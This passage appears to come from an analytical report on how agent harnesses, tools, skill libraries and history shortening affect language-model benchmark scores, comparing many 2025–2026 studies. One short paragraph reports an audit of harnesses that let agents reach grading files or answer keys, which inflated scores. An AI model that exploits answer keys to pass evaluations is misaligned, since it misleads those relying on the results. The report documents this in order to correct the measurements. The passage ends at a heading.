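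Another LATS estimate, a gain equivalent to about 400 times the training compute on questions that require combining Wikipedia articles, deserves little weight. GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5 on these questions, and LATS raised GPT-3.5's score by 39 points over a simple agent loop. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the gap between the models had been 25 points, the same formula would have given 36. LATS also had up to 50 attempts at each question, and after every answer the agent learned whether it was correct, which a user who needed the agent couldn't tell it.

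### Larger and newer models

A multiplier measured on one model may not apply to the next. Schick and colleagues also trained smaller models to use tools, and found that tools mostly didn't help below about 775 million parameters. Davidson and colleagues concluded from this and similar cases that larger models often benefit more.

Their own follow-up calculation for step-by-step reasoning points the other way. The gain of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training text for its size. When they repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The newer models were probably better trained, but the benchmarks were also less mathematical, so the drop can't be attributed to the models alone. On the eighth benchmark, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten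 points, yet the formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would normally mean that reasoning was harmful. This happened because, without step-by-step reasoning, the larger model scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downward.

Whether the gain from LATS shrinks with a stronger model depends on how it is measured. LATS raised GPT-3.5's score from 46.9% with step-by-step prompting to 83.8%, a gain of 37 points, and GPT-4's from 80.1% to 92.7%, a gain of 13. The gain in points was about two-thirds smaller for GPT-4, but the share of failures eliminated fell only from 69% to 63%.

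More recent scores on bug-fixing tasks suggest that harnesses matter less for stronger models, though the comparison is weak. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The 73.2% score is from the older Opus 4. The survey compares only two harnesses with Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% and 77.6%, and the lower-scoring one is about 100 lines of Python. Few developers would test a new model in a harness they already knew to be poor, so the narrower range may partly reflect a lack of results from poor harnesses.

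Davidson and colleagues also left open how several gains combine. They suspected that the total falls well short of the product of the separate gains, and later experiments have tested this. They suggested that some techniques might be "one time gains", such as taking a majority vote or picking the best of several answers, which are obvious ideas that may be hard to improve on. Yet methods of picking the best answer have improved. Training a verifier on the correctness of each step, instead of only the final answer, gave a further gain of about 8 on mathematics.

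### A forecast from the same numbers

Lifland, Becker and Campos worked with SaferAI, which assesses risks from AI, to estimate how much more capable a leaked or openly released model might become as people find better ways to use it. They listed techniques by date, lowered most of the published gains to fit a hypothetical "average task", and guessed how well each technique would combine with earlier ones.

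Their running total for harnesses was 7 before LATS. They put LATS at 20 and multiplied it by 7^0.4, or about 2.2, for a new total of 44. The exponent is their guess at how much of the earlier gain remains when the new one is added. An exponent of 0 would have given a total of 20, and an exponent of 1 would have given 140.

Lifland and colleagues added tools, prompting, answer selection and extra training in a similar way and estimated growth of about tenfold per year. Other exponents they considered defensible gave fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and two problems support that caution. The techniques used more computation per task over time, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. They had also meant to count only techniques that cost at most 100 times as much to run, but by their own corrected figure LATS costs 168 times as much. Without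 LATS, the harness total would be 7 instead of 44.

Human researchers invented every technique on the list, so even an accurate trend of this kind would not be evidence of compounding. Lifland and colleagues also expected diminishing returns on any one model, arguing that no technique would realistically make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They concluded that the compute-equivalent gain has "serious flaws", especially over long periods, and recommended experiments that measure performance directly.

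### Comparing harnesses by price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, studied the question using newer agents and a different measure, the price of running them. They used results for 18 models on eight benchmarks, including programming, web browsing and scientific work, from a public leaderboard. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, set up that leaderboard with 21,730 agent runs, which cost about $40,000. It typically runs each model in both a general-purpose harness, where the model acts by writing Python, and a specialist one built for the benchmark. Claude Opus analyzed the results following instructions from Gundlach and colleagues.

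They converted accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An increase from 94% to 95% therefore counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. They then plotted the logit against cost for each harness.

In the strongest cases, a specialist harness matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this reduction to roughly two years of falling AI prices. The reduction is not a compute-equivalent gain of 100, because the calculation doesn't include training compute. The calculation also uses the best results for each harness at each price, so the models may differ as well as the harnesses.

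Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether the model or the harness explains more of the variation in accuracy. The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together explained about 52% of it. Adding which harness was used improved the fit more than adding which model was used.

It is easy to read too much into this result, for three reasons. Better models usually cost more, so holding price constant removes part of the model's contribution. Most of the specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit their effects to that benchmark, while it fits a single effect for each model across all eight. Finally, all 18 models were frontier models, and the choice of model would have mattered far more if the data had included one as weak as GPT-2.

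The most direct evidence on persistence is that one harness can help some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist harness made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests research and tool use, switching to the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others. Two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 percentage points between harnesses with a single model on the same benchmark. Across the leaderboard, mixed effects were about as common as uniform improvements. A harness gain therefore can't be treated as a fixed multiplier that carries over to any other model, even one released at the same time.

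Most of these comparisons use one general-purpose harness as the baseline, and the specialist harnesses would have looked even better against a weaker one. Some specialist harnesses may also be tuned too closely to their benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues could not separate the effects of memory, tools and other parts, and they had too little data over time to tell whether harnesses have been improving. They write that if developers are already close to the best possible designs, gains should continue briefly and then mostly stop, but they guess that harnesses will stay as important as they are now or become more important.

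## Experiments that vary the model and the harness separately

A leaderboard contains whatever combinations of model and harness people chose to run, so a harness may look good only because people paired it with good models. A crossed experiment avoids this by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Comparing one model's scores across harnesses shows how the harness affects that model, and repeating the comparison for each model shows whether the effect carries over to other models. Researchers ran many such experiments in 2026, and the gaps they found between harnesses range from nothing measurable to more than 40 points.

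### Small gaps

METR, a research organization, estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of the tasks an agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It usually runs models in one of two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result, and chooses the next action. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every step, others propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action runs. Skeptics suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimized for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex.

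Neither specialized harness, Claude Code or Codex, did significantly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the time horizons on random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, which is almost exactly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain Claude Code's tie with ReAct, since quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's result.

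This doesn't rule out a moderate difference. The baselines were strong, because in preliminary tests Opus 4.5 had done better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 had done better in Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a user who checks in on the work, but these agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found similar accuracy but very different token counts. It tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The token counts include failed attempts.

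| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap in accuracy is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a moderate improvement. With Qwen, for example, Goose trails OpenCode by 2 points, but the interval runs from 12 points behind to 8 points ahead. Vats and Golev also gave all three harnesses nearly the same standing instructions, including guides to debugging and testing, which removes one usual difference between harnesses.

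The fortyfold difference in tokens is also doubtful. Goose's totals come to about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or well under a thousand per turn, even though a harness normally resends the whole growing prompt on every turn. Goose reports only a single total, while the figures for the other two harnesses include cached text, and Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. They calculated the totals for OpenHands and OpenCode in the same way, and those differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. Token use can still vary much more between harnesses. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 pairings of harnesses with lightweight models and found that the choice of harness changed the tokens charged per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18 and accuracy by up to 44 points.

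*Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) found that the model mattered more than the harness on long professional tasks. On the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, scores varied by 18 points across models in the same harness, and by 5 to 6 points across harnesses with the same model. Stripping OpenClaw down to its core loop cut the cost by 41% and left accuracy about the same. But the benchmark is very hard, with an average success rate of 2.6% on its hardest tier, and a better harness can't show much advantage on tasks that almost every agent fails.

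### Large gaps and weak baselines

A large gap between two harnesses may mean that the better one adds something or that the worse one is broken. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) contains a clear example of a broken one. GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of bug-fixing tasks with a minimal connection between OpenClaw and the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full one. With the minimal connection, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strict text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole patch unusable. With the full connection, it edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch. The model could already fix most of the bugs, and the 52 extra points came mainly from getting its fixes to the grader intact.

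The best-known large gap comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from 45 scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard harness, and 78% in Claude Code, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Correcting faulty grading then raised the Claude Code score to 95%, but the fair comparison is 78% against 42% because that correction changed the benchmark rather than the harness. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also list the 42% and 78% scores, and the Claude Code run cost $87, about half the $169 for the CORE-Agent run.

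The team tested three other Claude models in both harnesses.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% | −4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% | +16 |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.1, although it does better on most other tests. This suggests that CORE-Agent was holding it back. The team thinks Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. In either case, the jump is little evidence of how much a model would gain from switching to Claude Code if its harness already suited it.

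Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, concludes from the same leaderboard that Claude Code's advantage grows with each generation of Claude, but he leaves out Opus 4.1, the one model that did worse with Claude Code. He also lists lower CORE-Agent scores for the two Sonnet models than the table does, 29% and 38%, so the size of the gap depends on which leaderboard run is used. With 45 tasks, only the last difference in the table is clearly larger than chance would produce.

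Starace's 28-point gap on GAIA may also be largely due to the baseline. He ran five models on 139 questions, with three attempts at each, in three harnesses: a simple loop, a team of a planner, an actor and a rater, and a harness that writes a plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the team. But the simple loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. Compared with the loop, those two harnesses multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, as we would expect if most of the gain came from the different tools rather than the teamwork or the planning.

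For Gemini 3.1 Pro, how the harness organizes the work may matter more. The model scored 75% with the team and 86% with the plan-first harness, although both had the same tools.

Two other choices affect the 28-point gap. It excludes attempts that hit a software fault at Anthropic, which mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, which he had not originally intended. A harness that makes the model plan may therefore have supplied thinking that the model would normally do itself.

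A harness can also raise a score by leaking the answers. Huang and Sun cite an audit of harnesses that gave agents access to grading files or answer keys. The score of one agent built on the ForgeCode harness fell from 81.8% to 71.7% when clean runs of the same model replaced the contaminated ones.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models get stronger

If training teaches models to do what harnesses do, the choice of harness should matter less for stronger models. Starace registered this prediction and three others before collecting his data.

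| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one model shows a gap of 10 points or more on the easier questions | Held, with 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stronger models show smaller gaps | Failed overall, but held for Claude models on the easier questions |
| The team beats the simple loop on the harder questions only | Mostly held for Claude models, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5 |
| Planning first helps most when a question comes with files | Failed |

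Excluding the faulty attempts, the gap on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three. On the harder questions, the gap was 26, 22 and 28 points. A strong model may need no help with easy questions. The test of the last prediction was weak because only 16 questions came with documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly in the simple loop.

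Bug-fixing provides better evidence of shrinking gaps. Mini-SWE-agent is a far simpler relative of SWE-agent that gives the model little more than a command line. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores to compare mini-SWE-agent with three fuller harnesses on successive Claude models. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the fuller harness eliminated.

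| Fuller harness | Model | mini-SWE-agent's score | Gain in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
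| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gains from SWE-agent and OpenHands shrink on both measures. The third harness, listed on the leaderboard only as "Tools", eliminated almost the same share of failures for both Sonnet models.

Later models don't continue the trend smoothly. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects benchmark scores, shows SWE-agent 7.6 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 0.4 ahead with Claude Opus 4.5. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent is half a point ahead. These scores may come from runs with different settings, so the small differences mean little, but the rebound with Sonnet 4.5 is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

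Hu and colleagues also compared mini-SWE-agent with the fuller OpenCode in their own experiment on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On 300 bug-fixing tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead narrowed from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. For DeepSeek, the lead was small with the weakest model, larger with the middle ones and only 0.6 points with the strongest. The weakest model may have been unable to use OpenCode's extra tools, and the strongest may not have needed them.

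Two other kinds of task gave the opposite result. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from scratch by observing how the original behaves. In GitTaskBench, it must work out how to use an existing code project to reach a stated goal. On both, only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with the strongest Qwen model and 7.3 with the strongest DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug-fixing, which would make them less dependent on the harness for such tasks. That would be absorption, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two benchmarks also differ from bug-fixing in length and difficulty.

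The largest of these grids, in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), covers more general work. The study ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, with one run per combination. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, largely because it had trouble with Goose's tools. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a very low score in one harness both lowers a model's average and increases its variation.

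The pattern is also weaker under stricter grading. The average score in *Harness-Bench* gives partial credit. When only fully completed tasks count, even the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, varies by 9.1 points between harnesses. A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness, but whether it finishes may still depend on the harness.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026) tests models on long tasks in several languages. Of the models reported, the strongest was also the most sensitive to the choice of harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, a gap of 22.5 points, while the older Opus 4.7 had a gap of 18.5 points. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. If Anthropic trained its models on Claude Code, its newer models could be stronger and also more dependent on a particular harness.

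Donahue compares 64 pairs of scores from public leaderboards, each pair for one model in two harnesses. The median gap is 15.6 points, and the gap is slightly larger for stronger models. But many of the pairs compare a harness designed for the benchmark with a generic one, and for some benchmarks he took the highest and lowest scores available for each model. His median therefore measures how much a poor choice of harness can lower a score, and it overestimates what a developer with a decent harness could still gain.

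The evidence that gaps shrink is therefore strongest for bug-fixing and much weaker for longer or less familiar work. Even for bug-fixing, the gains could shrink because scores are already close to the maximum.

### When a different harness changes the ranking

If a better harness helped every model equally, the models' ranking would stay the same. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found large departures from this pattern in tests of five recent models, each with the same four harnesses, plus Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT. These are the percentages of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each combination solved.

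| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |

Claude scores 8 points higher than GPT in OpenHands but 30 points lower in PI. Each model attempted every task once in each harness, so the 8-point lead amounts to five tasks and could be luck, but the 38-point swing between the harnesses is too large for that. Even if Claude's lead in OpenHands isn't real, the harness that suits one model clearly doesn't suit the other.

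Changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. In *PolyWorkBench*, Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.1 by 14 points in Claude Code but trails it by 8 in Codex. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found such reversals. Codex worked best for Qwen but poorly for Kimi, and OpenCode was the best single harness across the three models tested.

A developer's own harness isn't reliably the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, but Codex never gave GPT its highest. The DeepSeek Harness gave DeepSeek its best score on Terminal-Bench and its worst on the other two. Higher spending didn't ensure a better score either. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in the DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

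Records of individual runs show how a small design choice in the harness can produce a large gap. On one task, Kimi had to move text within an image using the program GIMP, and it left out the command that closes GIMP. PI sets no time limit on commands, so GIMP waited for input until the 40 minutes allowed for the task ran out. The openJiuwen harness stopped a similar command after five minutes and reported the timeout to Kimi, which then identified the missing command, checked the image and passed.

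PI lost 34 runs to commands that never returned. GPT did well in PI partly because it set time limits on more than half of its commands, which other harnesses do for the model. OpenHands lost 55 runs because it ends a run after several identical failing actions. In 48 of those runs, Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

A programmer could fix either fault quickly. The gain would be large for Kimi and small for GPT, and it would come only once, since a time limit can't be added twice. Li and colleagues built the openJiuwen agent themselves from that framework's components, and on two benchmarks they told it how much time remained. Its lead with Kimi on all three benchmarks may therefore depend partly on their additions.

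*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how closely a ranking of models stays the same when the harness changes. A score of 1 means that different harnesses rank the models identically. The estimates range from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard. The web-browsing estimate has a wide 95% interval, from nearly 0 to 0.58, because the leaderboard tried only two harnesses on that benchmark.

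The figure for CORE-Bench can be high even though Opus 4.1 has the best CORE-Agent score and the worst Claude Code score of the four Claude models above. The benchmark's 34 models differ widely in strength, so a few similar models can change places without changing the overall order much. More tasks would not settle such reversals. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited further tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks' model rankings by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few harnesses.

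### Why the studies disagree

In a study called Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues ran five models in five agent designs on six benchmarks. Among closed models, according to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the overall variation in scores than the agent design did, but the design still mattered for any given model. Exgentic is the source of the often repeated claim that the model explains far more of the variation than the harness. *How good is your harness?*, an analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by Hardy and colleagues, finds instead that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. They could not tell from their pooled data which of the two varied more.

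The shares of variance attributed to models and harnesses depend heavily on which models are in the sample, as with Gundlach and colleagues' regression. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench grid, excluding Claude Code and Codex, differences between the models' averages account for 88% of the variance and differences between the harnesses' averages for 2%. The other 10% comes from particular pairings and from chance. Without Kimi and DeepSeek, the two weakest models, the shares become 48% for models, 11% for harnesses and 41% for pairings and chance. The harness's share is small in both cases because its effects partly cancel. Moving from OpenHands to PI lowers Claude's score by 27 points and raises GPT's by 11, so the average changes much less than either score. The shares also depend on the choice of statistical model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026)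 compares eight ways of dividing up the variance, since no single division follows from the data alone.

Differences in the tasks explain some of the disagreement. A task's length probably matters only when it exposes a weakness in the harness, for instance by giving a command more chances to hang. The GAIA and ProgramBench results for strong models fit the idea that harnesses matter most on long tasks, but the gaps were small on METR's tasks and *Agents' Last Exam*, which also include long ones. Some features intended for long tasks are rarely used. With Kimi in openJiuwen, the harness had to shorten the history in only one of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks.

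The measured difference between harnesses also depends on how hard the tasks are. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between two and six of those 63 tasks, so its scores could not differ much between harnesses. On an easier set of terminal tasks, its scores in the same four harnesses differed by up to 11 points.

The choice of baseline probably explains more than either. The CORE-Bench jump, the patch-writing failure and Qwen's collapse in Goose all involve a harness that suited the model badly or barely worked. Gaps between two harnesses that work well are more often 10 points or less. GPT-5's advantage in Codex also varied with the comparison harness. Codex did no better than Triframe on METR's tasks, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The tasks differed too, so the baseline may not fully explain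 the difference.

Some models do work better with particular harnesses, but choosing a harness for each model in advance helps less than the grids suggest. In *Harness-Bench*, using each model's best harness beats using OpenCode for every model by about one point on average, and part of that advantage is luck. When Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested it on held-out tasks, the average score differed from that of a single shared harness by no more than 0.14 points, though the share of tasks completed in full was 2.5 to 2.7 points higher.

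## Whether several harness improvements add up

Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, and each of two fixes, used alone, lets it complete 20 of them. If the fixes work on different tasks, the agent completes 40 with both, and the gains are additive. If they work on the same tasks, the gains overlap completely and the total stays at 20. If success with one fix is unrelated to success with the other, the first leaves 80 failures and the second leaves 80% of those, or 64, so the agent completes 36. The gains are then multiplicative, because the shares of remaining failures multiply.

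The total can also fall outside the range from 20 to 40. It can exceed 40 if some tasks fail for two reasons and pass only with both fixes. It can be less than 20 if the fixes interfere with each other, for instance by filling the prompt with conflicting instructions.

Researchers test combinations by adding parts to a plain harness one at a time, or by removing them one at a time from a full harness (an ablation). The two methods can disagree about the same part. If two fixes overlap completely, adding either one alone improves performance, but removing either one from the full harness doesn't reduce it. The opposite happens when two fixes work only together, because adding one alone doesn't help and removing one loses the gain from both.

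### Separate edits and joint edits

*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divided an open-source harness, Terminus-2, into five modules: the main loop, tool use, new output handling, history handling, and the completion check. The agent's own model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, compared successful and failed attempts at 120 practice tasks and rewrote one module at a time, starting from the original harness each time. It then merged the five new modules and spent one more round removing duplicates and conflicts. For comparison, the model also edited all five modules jointly and, separately, edited the undivided harness, with the same total amount of editing.

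The table shows results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three attempts at each. The last two columns convert the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Harness | Score | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 52 | 27 |
| Only history handling edited | 49.4% | 55 | 27 |
| Only completion check edited | 49.4% | 58 | 28 |
| Only output handling edited | 49.8% | 58 | 30 |
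| Only tool use edited | 50.2% | 56 | 27 |
| Only main loop edited | 50.6% | 57 | 31 |
| Five separate edits, merged | 52.4% | 58 | 32 |
| Five modules edited jointly | 44.2% | 55 | 22 |
| Whole harness edited freely | 46.4% | 57 | 22 |

The merged harness gained 4.9 points, more than the 3.0 from the best module alone but much less than the 11.6 that the separate gains sum to. The improvements therefore stack, but they overlap heavily. The extra round of editing may account for some of the merged harness's lead, and when counting tasks solved at least once, it did no better than two of the single-module versions.

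Joint editing made the agent less reliable but not less capable. With either jointly edited harness, it solved more tasks at least once in three attempts than with the original, but fewer tasks three times out of three. Wu and colleagues think that when everything changes at once, the model can't identify which change caused a failure. Shah and Kathrotia also found, on another set of bug-fixing tasks, that testing edits one module at a time worked better than rewriting the whole harness.

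Repeated attempts at the same task often give different results, so two of these scores could differ by about 5 points by chance alone. Each of the single-module gains could therefore be due to chance, and so could the finding that joint editing did worse than no editing. The 8-point gap between merged and joint editing is less likely to come from chance in the final test, though repeating either search might produce different edits. The merged harness also gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2 to 3.5 points with two other models, so it probably does improve on the original.

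ModularRSI also includes a component that combines similar functions and activates only the ones relevant to the current task. Without it, the score was 49.8%, slightly lower than the best single module's. This difference could also be luck, but studies of much larger collections found the same problem.

### Growing libraries of skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of job. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the full file if the skill seems relevant. Installing another skill is perhaps the easiest way to add an improvement to a harness. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) cites a count showing that the number of public skills rose from 2,179 to 40,285 within three weeks in early 2026.

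In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills raised success by 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 on tasks with two or three, and 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Each group contains different tasks, so the smaller gain in the last group doesn't show that a fourth skill does harm. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) audited the benchmark's code and found that grading faults had inflated the average gain. Excluding the affected cases lowered it from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Zhang and Long found no task on which skills did significant harm.

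Adding many more skills can lower success even when a smaller set helps. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment on 38 pairings of a task and a model in which every skill raised success by at least 4 points. Expanding these helpful sets to 202 skills lowered the success rate by 21 points. According to the review, this is a selected case, not a typical effect. Choosing pairings for their high scores also partly favors lucky runs, so some of the drop might have appeared on a second run without the added skills.

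The skills go unused more than they cancel each other out. In *Skill-Use* (2026), agents mostly found the right skill when it was the only one installed. They found it noticeably less often when nine irrelevant skills were added, especially if the model was weaker, but going up to 30 changed little. In most failures, the agent opened no skill. *Lost in Implicit Routing* found the same as skill libraries grew.

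Estimates of how many skills an agent can handle vary. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) puts the limit at roughly 50 to 100 for the GPT models it tested on artificial skills. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey that plots the same experiment, reports that the model chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

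The limit also depends on how the harness presents the skills. *SkillAlign* (2026) gave an agent 1,000 skills for simulated household tasks. The agent scored 47.9 when the harness showed the skills in full and 72.1 when the harness compressed them, though performance fell again at 2,000 skills. Adding skills to a small library can still help. In *OptSkills* (2026), going from 46 to 56 skills for mathematical optimization raised the average score from 60.4% to 62.0%. Skills add up only as long as the agent can pick out the right ones, and a better selection method can improve performance more than adding many more skills.

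### When a simple part makes others redundant

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain command line with a catalogue of specialized tools for office work. It tests both on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which contains tasks from banking, consulting and law. Scores include partial credit.

| Tools available | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
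|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue only | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Command line only | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Both | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Command line and self-written tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | 46.9% | 45.9% |

The value of each part depends on what the harness already contains. Adding the command line to the catalogue raised scores on TheAgentCompany by more than 20 points, while adding the catalogue to the command line did not detectably improve scores on either benchmark. The command line alone also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than the catalogue alone. The gap on TheAgentCompany may be this large partly because Mak and colleagues had to build the catalogue themselves, as the benchmark has none.

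The last row is relevant to compounding because the agent could write its own tools and keep them for later tasks. Opus wrote 32 tools during the 480 APEX-Agents tasks and reused 14 of them in later tasks. Its calls to reused tools succeeded about as often as freshly written commands, while GPT-5.5's calls to reused tools succeeded less often than freshly written commands. These models can write a suitable command whenever they need one, so a stored tool helps them little.

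Other parts work only in combination. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer. Giving GPT-5.5 a command line in addition to the screen and mouse lowered its score by about 24 points in a preliminary run. The benchmark's developers then added a short hint on when to use the command line and when to use the screen and mouse.

The savings from two ways of shortening an agent's history overlap almost completely. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared hiding all but the last ten tool outputs with having a model summarize older turns. With Qwen3-Coder 480B on SWE-bench Verified, hiding old output cut the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61, and summaries cut it to $0.64. The solve rate stayed between 53% and 55% throughout. A hybrid of the two cost only 7% less than hiding alone, whereas independent savings would have cut the cost to about a quarter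 of the original. The savings overlap probably because both methods remove much the same text. In preliminary tests, tool output made up about 84% of an average turn.

Shortening the history can lower the solve rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, hiding old output lowered it from 40.4% to 36.4%, and summaries lowered it to 31.4%. Summaries didn't clearly beat the simpler method of hiding old output in any of the five model setups.

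### More agents

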